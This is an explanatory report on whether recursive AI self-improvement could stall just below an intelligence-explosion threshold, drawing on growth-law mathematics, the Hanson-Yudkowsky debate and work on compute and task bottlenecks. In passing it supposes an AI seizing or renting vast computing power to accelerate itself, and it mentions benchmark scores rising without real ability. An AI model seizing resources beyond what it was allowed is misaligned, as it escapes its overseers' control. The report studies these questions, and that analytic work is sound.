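# Could recursive self-improvement stall just below an intelligence explosion, and what would competition do?

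## What threshold is meant, and what would it be to stall below it?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next ones. Above a certain threshold, each round of improvement makes the next one quicker, so AI progress keeps accelerating. This sustained acceleration, driven by AI's own contribution to AI research, is an intelligence explosion. Below the threshold, each round is harder than the last by more than the improved systems can make up, and progress slows even if AI does all the research.

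Such a loop could involve chips, factories and money. A software intelligence explosion is the narrower case in which better algorithms alone produce the acceleration while the number of computer chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) focuses on this case because it could happen especially fast without manufacturing delays. The paper uses "software" to mean nearly everything except hardware, including model architectures, training methods, data, and the tools that developers build around a model.

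### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The argument for an explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'"

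Good's premises don't show that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They give us a machine that designs better than people do, but leave open how much better its successor will be and how much time, experimentation and computing power it will take to build. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor that is 10 percent better, and the successor needs two years to find the next 10 percent because the easy ideas have gone. Every machine in the series is better than its designer, as Good supposed, but progress still slows. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the time and resources needed for the next one low enough.

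Good offered only guesses about cost. In 1965, he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had imagined that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more. He doesn't defend these figures in either paper, and they cover the cost of reaching ultraintelligence, not the cost of each step after it.

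Later writers focused on the step that Good had said would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument as explicit premises and identified the move from AI above human level to AI far above it as the key claim. Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors run the designers of still faster processors. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the thesis as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

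Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Physicists use k for roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron in such a pile leads to. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches, which brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky doesn't intend this as an argument by analogy, and the comparison is misleading in one respect. When k is below 1, the neutron level settles at a constant value, whereas research with poor returns can keep growing, but more and more slowly.

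Forethought gives a toy model in which one AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same chips can run two such researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the workforce doubles each time while the work triples. If the work instead grows by only half each time, the second doubling takes three papers and lasts a month and a half. Each later doubling is shorter still, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

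### What writers mean by the words

"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. Whitfill and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, report that some people, including Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, while others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic piece, elsewhere distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies' own productivity begins to compound.

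*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term "recursive self-improvement", at its loosest, fits almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. This breadth is less of a problem than it seems, because a definition that required runaway growth would rule out in advance any process that stays below a threshold.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder condition in which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This report uses the milder sense, because the laws of physics would rule out an explosion in the strict sense almost immediately.

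### Two thresholds that are easy to run together

Returns to research, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The returns threshold is r = 1. A fully automated software loop accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

A stall just below this threshold would be a gradual slowdown. Forethought calculates that at r = 0.7 each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. By the same rule, at r = 0.95 each takes only about 4 percent longer. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the doubling time would have grown by less than half, and an outside observer could easily mistake this for steady exponential growth. Exactly steady growth requires r to equal 1, which looks like a very unlikely coincidence, though Forethought suggests it might happen if people put up barriers whenever progress felt too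 fast and removed them when it felt too slow, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns.

The automation threshold is the share of research tasks that AI must perform before the feedback loop can sustain acceleration. If AI instantly does nine tenths of the work in a research project and people still do the rest, the project runs ten times faster, and further improvements to the AI add no speed until it takes over some of the remaining tenth. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports an example of it within the company, where human code review became a new bottleneck as AI increased the amount of code. A bottleneck is an input or task that limits total progress however abundant the others become.

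The automation threshold depends on how far abundant machine work can substitute for scarce human work. If no substitution is possible, the threshold is 100 percent. But Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI developers and their machines as a single research system and finds that gains can amplify from one development cycle to the next with people still in the loop, as long as they check and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous workflow can still fall short if too much of its output fails evaluation. The tipping point in this model is where feedback balances rising difficulty, and a system can cross it without reaching any particular level of intelligence.

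AI could do every research task and still face returns too poor for acceleration, a point Cunningham and colleagues make against Good. Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" is an extreme version, in which engineers build machines equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them together accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Returns could also be high enough for acceleration while people still have to do some necessary job, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and this holds back the rest of the research. To sustain acceleration, a software loop has to clear both thresholds, one for automation and one for returns.

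### Slowing, ceiling and last-task stall

Progress that never becomes explosive can fail to do so in different ways, and they feel quite different from inside.

**Slowing** is growth that keeps decelerating. An example is someone learning a foreign language by reading. The more words they know, the faster they read and the sooner they meet new words, so there is feedback. But the words they have yet to learn turn up more and more rarely, which slows their learning more than faster reading speeds it up, so they keep learning for life but at a falling rate.

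**A ceiling** is an upper limit on capability. A household that spends its heating savings on more insulation has a feedback loop too, but the loop ends when the heating bill reaches zero. Parts of AI software have such limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50 percent efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two.

**A last-task stall** happens when tasks AI cannot do hold back research. Similarly, a kitchen with one oven can hire any number of cooks to chop and stir, but the oven still limits how fast it can make dinner.

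Only the ceiling stops progress outright, because no further improvement is possible there. In Forethought's slowing example, the tenth doubling takes more than six years, but it and every later doubling still happen. The kitchen with more cooks still serves dinner, and much faster than it did with one.

A ceiling can also lie above the threshold. In Burtsev's model, research becomes harder without limit as capability nears the most that a given research approach can yield, so a loop that was amplifying its gains must eventually stop doing so. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end this way, or that end because AI improved one component of the software and left another unchanged. A ceiling therefore causes a stall below an explosion only if it is low enough for progress to reach it before any long acceleration begins. Good considered a ceiling on machine intelligence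 in 1962 and thought it "odds on" that none exists. Chalmers accepts that physics imposes one, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near it.

### The two opposed arguments

One argument that progress will settle below the threshold is that researchers make the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. On this view, AI research is another such industry. Automating it gives progress a large boost, perhaps a very large one, but the boost fades as new ideas get harder to find or as the tasks machines still cannot do hold up the rest. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for self-improving machines soon far exceeding human intelligence rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about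 growth.

The opposing argument is that rivalry will drive some developer over the threshold. Anthropic writes that the incentive to defect quietly from a pause is enormous, since "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." A developer who sees a way to automate one more task, or to get more from each experiment, will take it for fear that a competitor will do so first. With many developers trying many approaches, only one has to succeed, and even that may not be necessary, because in Burtsev's model improvements that pass between organisations can make the research ecosystem self-amplifying even when no single organisation is.

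The settling argument must assume that r stays below 1, or that some necessary tasks stay out of AI's reach. This must be true of later research approaches as well as today's, since a major scientific advance could open up a fresh supply of easy improvements. The argument depends little on the speed of the loop. In Burtsev's model, the time between an improvement and its return in a successor system affects how quickly gains amplify, but not which side of the threshold the system is on. Speed does matter to whether the world would have plenty of time. In Forethought's case of r = 0.7, a slowing loop that starts with a doubling time of one month yields a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year.

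The rivalry argument must assume that the threshold is within reach and that competitors can do something to cross it. Extra effort may not be enough, because in Burtsev's basic model more compute, money or researchers speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies its gains. Rivalry would have to change the returns themselves, the share of tasks that AI performs, or how readily improvements spread between developers. The argument also needs a fairly short generation time, which is the time the loop takes to get from one improved system to the next. If that takes years, competitors can copy a leader's advance and governments can intervene before the lead compounds, which removes much of the reason to race.

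## How do returns to research decide between explosion and stall?

Economists wrote a short equation to describe human research. When applied to a software loop that AI runs without human help, the equation gives the threshold that returns to research must exceed for an explosion. It also shows that progress would slow gently just below that threshold, so it is useful for checking Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement should either fizzle or run away.

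### The growth law

The economist Charles Jones published a standard version of the equation in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the useful work done per unit of computing, and dA/dt is the rate at which A grows. L is research labour, and the constant δ sets the overall pace.

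The exponent λ measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work, with lower values meaning more duplication. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at λ = 0.5.

The exponent β measures diminishing returns. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or the proportional gain per unit of time:

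(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff's yearly percentage gain halves each time A doubles. If β is 2, it falls to a quarter with each doubling.

While people do all the research, L doesn't depend on A. If the number of researchers doubles every ten years, A eventually settles into a steady pace, doubling λ/β times every ten years. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Any positive r will therefore produce steady exponential growth in an industry whose research staff keeps growing exponentially.

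Full automation changes this, because labour now depends on efficiency. Let C be the compute that runs the AI researchers. The amount of research they do is then

L = C · A

since a doubling of A lets the same chips run two researchers where they ran one. Putting this into the growth law gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. With C fixed, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which is to say if r is greater than 1. If the two exponents are equal, the effects cancel and growth is exactly exponential. Above the threshold, A reaches infinity in a finite time, though no real system could follow the equation that far.

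δ and C don't affect whether the loop is above or below the threshold. A one-time hundredfold increase in chips would speed up every doubling by the same factor, but with r = 0.9, each doubling would still take longer than the one before. A stock of chips that keeps growing has a different effect because it gives the loop a rising input from outside.

Setting L equal to C · A also treats a better researcher as equivalent to more researchers. Yudkowsky thinks this misses most of what matters, since no number of chimpanzees could replace one human scientist. He expects the largest gains from better-designed minds, smaller gains from faster or bigger ones, and the smallest from extra copies. If he is right, doubling A might more than double effective labour, and the loop could accelerate at an r somewhat below 1. If effective labour rose as A^1.5, for example, the threshold would fall to about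 r = 0.67.

Epoch AI warns of the opposite error, that the simple model may make acceleration look too easy. Research needs experiments as well as thought, and better software may not much reduce the compute that experiments use.

The condition has the same form in a larger model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many sectors, where research in each sector makes the others more productive. Growth in this model becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops overcome diminishing returns.

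### Life near the threshold

If λ = 1, meaning that nobody duplicates anyone else's work, then β = 1/r and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Forethought's toy model of AI researchers writing papers fits this formula. Its r is about 0.63 in the version where the work needed triples with each doubling, and about 1.7 in the version where it grows by half.

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. The table shows how long they take at different values of r, counting the first doubling as one unit of time.

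| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 512 | 1,023 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times as long | 2 | 14.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.007 times as long | 1.07 | 10.3 |
| 1 | the same | 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.94 times as long | 0.57 | 7.7 |

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of large language models has recently doubled about every six months. If the first doubling took six months, the full thousandfold improvement would take five years at r = 1, a little over seven at r = 0.9 and just under four at r = 1.1. At r = 0.5 it would take more than five hundred years.

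Progress just below the threshold therefore hardly resembles a plateau. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes only a year even at r = 0.9. Ten doublings take 10.3 times as long as the first at r = 0.99 and 9.7 times as long at r = 1.01, a difference too small to detect in any real measurement. Growth at r = 1.01 is technically explosive, but the equation takes about 146 times the length of the first doubling, or 73 years, to reach infinity.

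With λ = 1, software efficiency below the threshold eventually grows as time raised to the power r/(1 − r). At r = 0.9, that is the ninth power of time. At r = 0.5, growth is linear, so efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year.

Returns would have to be much poorer to cause a near-standstill. Epoch AI's median estimate of r for the US economy is about 0.25. With returns that poor, each doubling in an automated software loop would take eight times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take four years, the third 32 years and the fourth 256 years. Most people would call this a plateau, although the equation has no ceiling. If r is near 1, a near-standstill would require a ceiling or a last-task stall.

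More duplicated work means a lower λ, which lowers r. But for any given r below the threshold, a lower λ makes the slowdown milder, because each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. At r = 0.5, ten doublings take about 75 units of time if λ = 0.5 and 1,023 if λ = 1.

### Yudkowsky's keyhole

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that a self-improving AI is very unlikely to follow a middle course between stall and explosion. It should either stall quickly, as its improvements stop leading to others, or "go FOOM", his term for an extremely fast rise to superintelligence. Steady growth in between would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", a narrow set of cases that Yudkowsky calls the "soft takeoff keyhole".

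Feedback changes the shape of a growth curve. If a bond pays a fixed sum each year, its owner's total earnings rise in a straight line. If the owner spends each payment on more bonds, the earnings grow exponentially. Yudkowsky describes this as folding the curve in on itself. The equation y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y), so the rate of progress depends on how far the process has already come instead of on how much time has passed.

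In Yudkowsky's next example, a process that is already exponential begins to speed itself up. Suppose computing speed doubles every eighteen months while human researchers think at a constant speed. If the researchers ran on the newest chips, the second doubling would take nine months and the third four and a half, and speed would reach infinity after thirty-six months. He uses the example to show that a past trend is a poor guide to the future once its output begins to drive it, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast.

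Feeding improvements back into the system that made them can also produce almost nothing. In 2008 posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When it optimises its own code, it becomes perhaps 50 percent faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few rounds of useful changes and then stalled. Each program could find only a limited number of improvements, and after making them it had no further gains to build on.

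Yudkowsky compares a stall and an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction just below and just above criticality. When k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, is 0.9994, a single neutron starts a chain of about 1,700 neutrons before the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the value in Fermi's Chicago pile, the number of neutrons grows until someone stops the reaction. The atoms behave the same way in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because k differs by about a tenth of a percent. Similarly, a smooth change in the quality of an AI could produce an abrupt change in what self-improvement achieves.

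The comparison also concerns speed. In Yudkowsky's account, about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. Without them the Chicago pile would have been below criticality, so the reaction could grow only as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Someone who kept adding uranium to see what happened could have gone from slow growth to fast growth with no time to react.

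### How narrow the keyhole is

The nuclear number, k, is a different kind of quantity from r. In a pile, any constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, with no fine-tuning needed. The nearest equivalent of k in research is the software's efficiency after a round of work divided by its efficiency before. This ratio is above 1 whenever the round finds any improvement. The value of r determines whether the ratio rises or falls from one round to the next. In nuclear terms, a research loop with r = 0.9 is always above criticality, but by a shrinking margin.

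Extra uranium can push a pile past its critical point, but under the growth law, extra compute by itself only makes an AI improve faster. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over or rents a huge amount of computing power, which he suggests could push it past the critical point. He supposes that ten thousand times the compute might make the AI improve itself ten times as fast, which corresponds to λ = 0.25. The fifty years would become five, but r would stay the same. To cross the threshold, the AI would have to use the compute to reach a kind of idea with better returns.

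Yudkowsky is right that exactly steady growth is unlikely, since r would have to stay at exactly 1. But r could also be slightly below 1, in which case growth slows gradually, and the slowdown can last for decades. Fizzling and exploding cover these outcomes only if "fizzle" includes everything from a compiler that improves once to a loop that makes software a thousand times as efficient in seven years.

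In a related objection, a commenter called Phil asked under *Hard Takeoff* how anyone could call one kind of path unlikely if, as the post concedes, nobody can predict the path of a takeoff quantitatively. Yudkowsky answered that these are different problems, just as predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is much harder than estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He then restated his claim in terms of speed, saying that an AI's progress would be either so slow that people saw it as stuck or so fast that they could not follow it, because the human timescale is a tiny part of the range of possible timescales.

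The growth law makes this version easier to test. Starting from a doubling time of six months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 27 years at r = 0.7 and about three years at r = 1.2. Any r between those values gives a time that fits within a human career, so the keyhole is quite wide in terms of r. The starting speed matters just as much. If the first doubling took a day, the same range of r would give a thousandfold improvement in between six days and eight weeks. Yudkowsky has a reason to expect a fast start, since processors perform billions of steps a second while neurons fire about a hundred times. His restated claim therefore depends on machine speed at least as much as on finely balanced returns.

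Yudkowsky's historical evidence also looks weaker under the growth law. He argues that natural selection, applying a roughly constant pressure, improved our ancestors' brains at a steady or rising rate. He notes that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In the growth law, steady absolute gains from constant effort mean that β = 1. If λ = 1, this puts r exactly at the threshold, and only a rising rate of improvement would put it above. The result also depends on how we measure brains. Fossils record brain size rather than research ability, and progress that is steady on one measure can speed up or slow down on another.

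The thirty-six-month explosion in chip speed has a clearer problem. The calculation assumes that past research input was constant, which amounts to setting β to 0, or no diminishing returns. The speed of human thought was constant, but as Yudkowsky himself points out, Intel spent exponentially more researcher-hours and money on each generation of processors. He adds that computing power grew faster than this spending. If so, r for chips was above 1, and chip research would still accelerate if the chips did it, though much less than in his example.

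### When r itself changes

So far r has been constant, but it doesn't have to be. If researchers use up the easy ideas first, β rises and r falls as the software improves. Suppose β rises by 0.05 with each doubling, from 0.8 to 1.2, which lowers r from 1.25 to 0.83. The doublings get shorter at first, until the fifth and sixth take about 70 percent as long as the first. Then they lengthen again, and the tenth takes as long as the first. Over these ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, growth stays close to a steady exponential even though nothing holds r at 1. If β keeps rising at this rate, the fifteenth doubling takes more than three times as long as the first.

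This makes it hard to predict a loop's future from its recent pace. An early acceleration would show that r was above 1 at the time, but progress might still slow a few doublings later. Yudkowsky similarly writes in the 2008 posts that a search for better designs can go through a long stretch of easy improvements and then reach a hard stretch, or the reverse.

Yudkowsky nevertheless expects the balance to tip towards explosion. He grants that some minds might make slow, steady progress on the border between the two outcomes, but thinks the border "need not be wide" and that any such mind would be moving towards the explosive side. For that to happen, r would have to rise as the AI improved, perhaps because each insight made the next easier to find. This is possible, but it is an extra assumption about research that doesn't follow from the feedback. If r is below 1 and constant or falling,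 the loop moves steadily away from an explosion.

Yudkowsky has a better argument against a stall near the human level. He sees no reason for the difficulty of building minds to rise sharply just after they match people. In the 2008 debate he therefore said we should not see an AI improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. The growth law has no stopping place there either. A loop slightly below the threshold would pass the human level at nearly full speed and be far beyond it before the slowdown mattered much.

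### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate, didn't deny that AI could improve AI. But he argued that a feedback loop is not a good reason to expect an explosion, because many feedback loops have never caused one.

Hanson illustrates this with an imaginary business plan. A company analyses many possible models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two groups. In the slow group investors lose most of their million dollars, and in the fast group they make billions. Even if the chance of the fast group is only one in a thousand, the investment looks excellent. The mistake is to treat the range of models as evidence about the world, where very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. The same criticism applies to the keyhole. Explosive values of r may take up most of the number line and steady growth only a single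 point, but this is not evidence of where the r of AI research lies.

Hanson argues that economic history offers many loops like the one Yudkowsky describes. More people produce more inventions, which support more people. Cheaper transport lets an economy specialise, and some of the specialists improve transport. Growth in one place makes growth elsewhere easier, but overall growth usually doesn't accelerate. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* argues that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, while overall growth rates have made only three large, sudden and lasting jumps. It concludes that one more factor is unlikely to cause another jump, unless there is some special reason to think it is like the factors behind those three.

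Hanson's closest historical case is Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team developed hypertext and the computer mouse, and used its own tools to improve those tools. Hanson suggests that if any group should have pulled ahead of the rest of the world, it was this one. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

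Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, and proposed a way to measure a loop's strength. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, their next doubling of chip power might take nineteen months instead of eighteen. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, older chips would slow them down proportionally. This reply seems fair. Better tools did not give Engelbart more engineers, so his labour hardly rose as his tools improved. His team was well short of the automation threshold, so its failure is weak evidence about r in a loop that is past it.

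Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on the main question than their tone suggests. Hanson said he wasn't claiming that nothing ever explodes, and Yudkowsky agreed that when returns are poor enough, a process with feedback can be slower than the same process without it. Their main remaining disagreement was about what causes diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thought that in human economies they come largely from bad incentives, the difficulty of running large organisations, and regulation, which need not affect a single mind. Hanson answered that taking the easiest gains first is a much more basic cause.

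Hanson also preferred theories that many researchers had already tested on familiar cases, and distrusted ones that Yudkowsky had devised for this case alone. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of predictions both made in passing, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better and that his preference looks like a good policy. Those predictions were about what would happen before superintelligence arrived, so they are only indirect evidence about the explosion itself.

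The growth law supports Hanson on low-hanging fruit. Incentives and organisation mostly affect λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel, while the exhaustion of easy ideas affects β. Even if a single well-coordinated mind wasted no effort and raised λ to 1, a β of 1.3 would give an r of only about 0.77, and the loop would slow down.

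## What could stop progress short of the threshold?

In the growth law, what a fully automated loop does depends only on r. Real research can also run into a task that AI can't do, a shortage of chips for experiments, or a limit on how good software can get. Any of these could prevent an explosion, but to cause a stall just below the threshold, an obstacle has to take effect there, not long before or after. Most of the obstacles have been proposed without a reason to expect them to take effect at that point.

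### Tasks that AI cannot do

By Amdahl's law, a project in which AI instantly does nine tenths of the work runs at most ten times as fast. Most of that speedup comes from the last few tasks automated. Suppose the project has ten tasks, each of which takes a month and can't start until the one before it ends. If AI makes one task instantaneous, the project takes nine months and runs 11 percent faster. Automating the ninth task also saves a month, but it doubles the project's speed by cutting the total from two months to one.

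If a fixed human staff must still do one of ten research tasks, even a tenfold speed-up would bring a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over the other nine tasks, and that λ = 1 and β = 1, so r = 1. The next tenfold improvement then takes about eight months, instead of the twenty it would take if efficiency kept doubling every six months. By that point ideas have become ten times harder to find, which cancels the speed-up, and growth keeps slowing from there.

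Economists call a task that limits the whole a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much weak links matter in the US economy. (Jones is the economist who published the growth law.) They use an elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. Below 1, if machines do tasks that account for a share s of all costs with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

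(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The ten-task project corresponds to σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which makes weak links more of a drag.

| σ | Gain from automating one third of costs | Gain from automating nine tenths of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times | 1 billion times |

Jones and Tonetti assign roughly one third of the US economy to cognitive work. At σ = 0.3, infinitely productive machines for all of that work would make the country less than a fifth richer. But this limit rises extremely fast as σ gets close to 1, so a weak link can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on σ, which is hard to measure.

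Historical evidence suggests that growth depends on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This figure is uncertain because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when, and because it falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1.

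They then add feedback, so that automation speeds up the search for ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. Their measure of this feedback's strength has a threshold at 1, like r, but covers the whole economy. The measure is 0.95 if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, and 2.06 if AI makes every kind of machine improve as fast as computers have.

The 0.95 case shows how an economy just below a threshold might grow. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the population grows by 1 percent a year, economic growth would eventually rise from 2 percent a year to 19 percent and stay there, but it would reach only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the 2.06 case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the work. If machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth in both cases eventually falls to about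 half a percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their tasks. In the 0.95 case, growth would look the same for the next 75 years whether or not such tasks existed.

One reply is that AI could take over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the drag from those that remain. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, far above Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. The disagreement is more about timing than mechanism. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the feedback eventually outweighs the drag unless they assume that some essential tasks always need people.

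The last tasks to be automated could hold progress just short of the automation threshold. If no task can substitute for another, that threshold is 100 percent. Developers automate whatever they can, so they end up just below it with only the hardest tasks left. But an AI that does 97 percent of the tasks may still be far from the threshold in time, because the last 3 percent could take a year or a century. The last task is also the most valuable one to automate, because it holds up everything else. A lasting stall therefore requires a task that AI can't do even when a large part of the industry is working only on automating it.

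Such a task is harder to name in AI research than in the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom, but AI researchers work mostly on computers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example closer to research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

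### Work that is hard to check

A computer can quickly check whether a piece of code runs faster, but it can't so easily check whether a line of research is promising. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, and less with work that is hard to check, such as designing new architectures.

Their model shows how this could produce a short-lived acceleration. Suppose AI can improve a part of the process that uses half the compute, but can't improve the rest. Progress on the first part may speed up for a while, but even if AI improves it until it needs no compute, total efficiency only doubles. Further progress then has to come from the other half.

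The gap between checkable and open-ended work could also make it unclear whether an explosion had happened. AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, so that algorithmic efficiency accelerates, while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think the fast-improving skills could plausibly include much of mathematics and coding. In that case, the loop would have crossed the threshold with little effect on much of the economy.

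Progress could also stall because a better AI system isn't necessarily better at improving AI systems. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods by which AI agents improve themselves, distinguishes an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. An improver can produce a series of better agents without getting any better itself. The survey also describes how unreliable feedback lets errors build up from one round to the next. For instance, when models try to correct their own answers without outside evidence, the answers sometimes get worse.

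In AI research, however, work is often hard to check only because the experiments take a lot of compute and time. A team can find out whether a new architecture is good, for example, by training a large model with it. The remaining danger is measuring the wrong thing, such as a benchmark score that rises while real ability doesn't. This could disrupt recursive self-improvement at any stage, and I see no reason to expect it just below the threshold in particular. Tests of AI on open-ended research are a better guide to when it might happen than any general argument.

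### Experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. In a software loop, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, counts this among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

How much the shortage matters depends on another elasticity of substitution, between research labour and experimental compute. It measures how far laboratories switch from one to the other when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is 2, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a laboratory to use about 20 percent more compute per researcher. If it is 0.5, the increase is about 5 percent. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for missing experiments. Below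 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without more compute eventually stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the threshold depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop explodes when r is above 1, as in the simple growth law. If it is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research. With a weight of one third, doubling the labour raises research effort by about 26 percent, and r has to exceed 3. If the elasticity is below 1, no value of r is high enough unless ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

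To estimate the elasticity, they collected 27 observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimated elasticity was 2.58. This estimate suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

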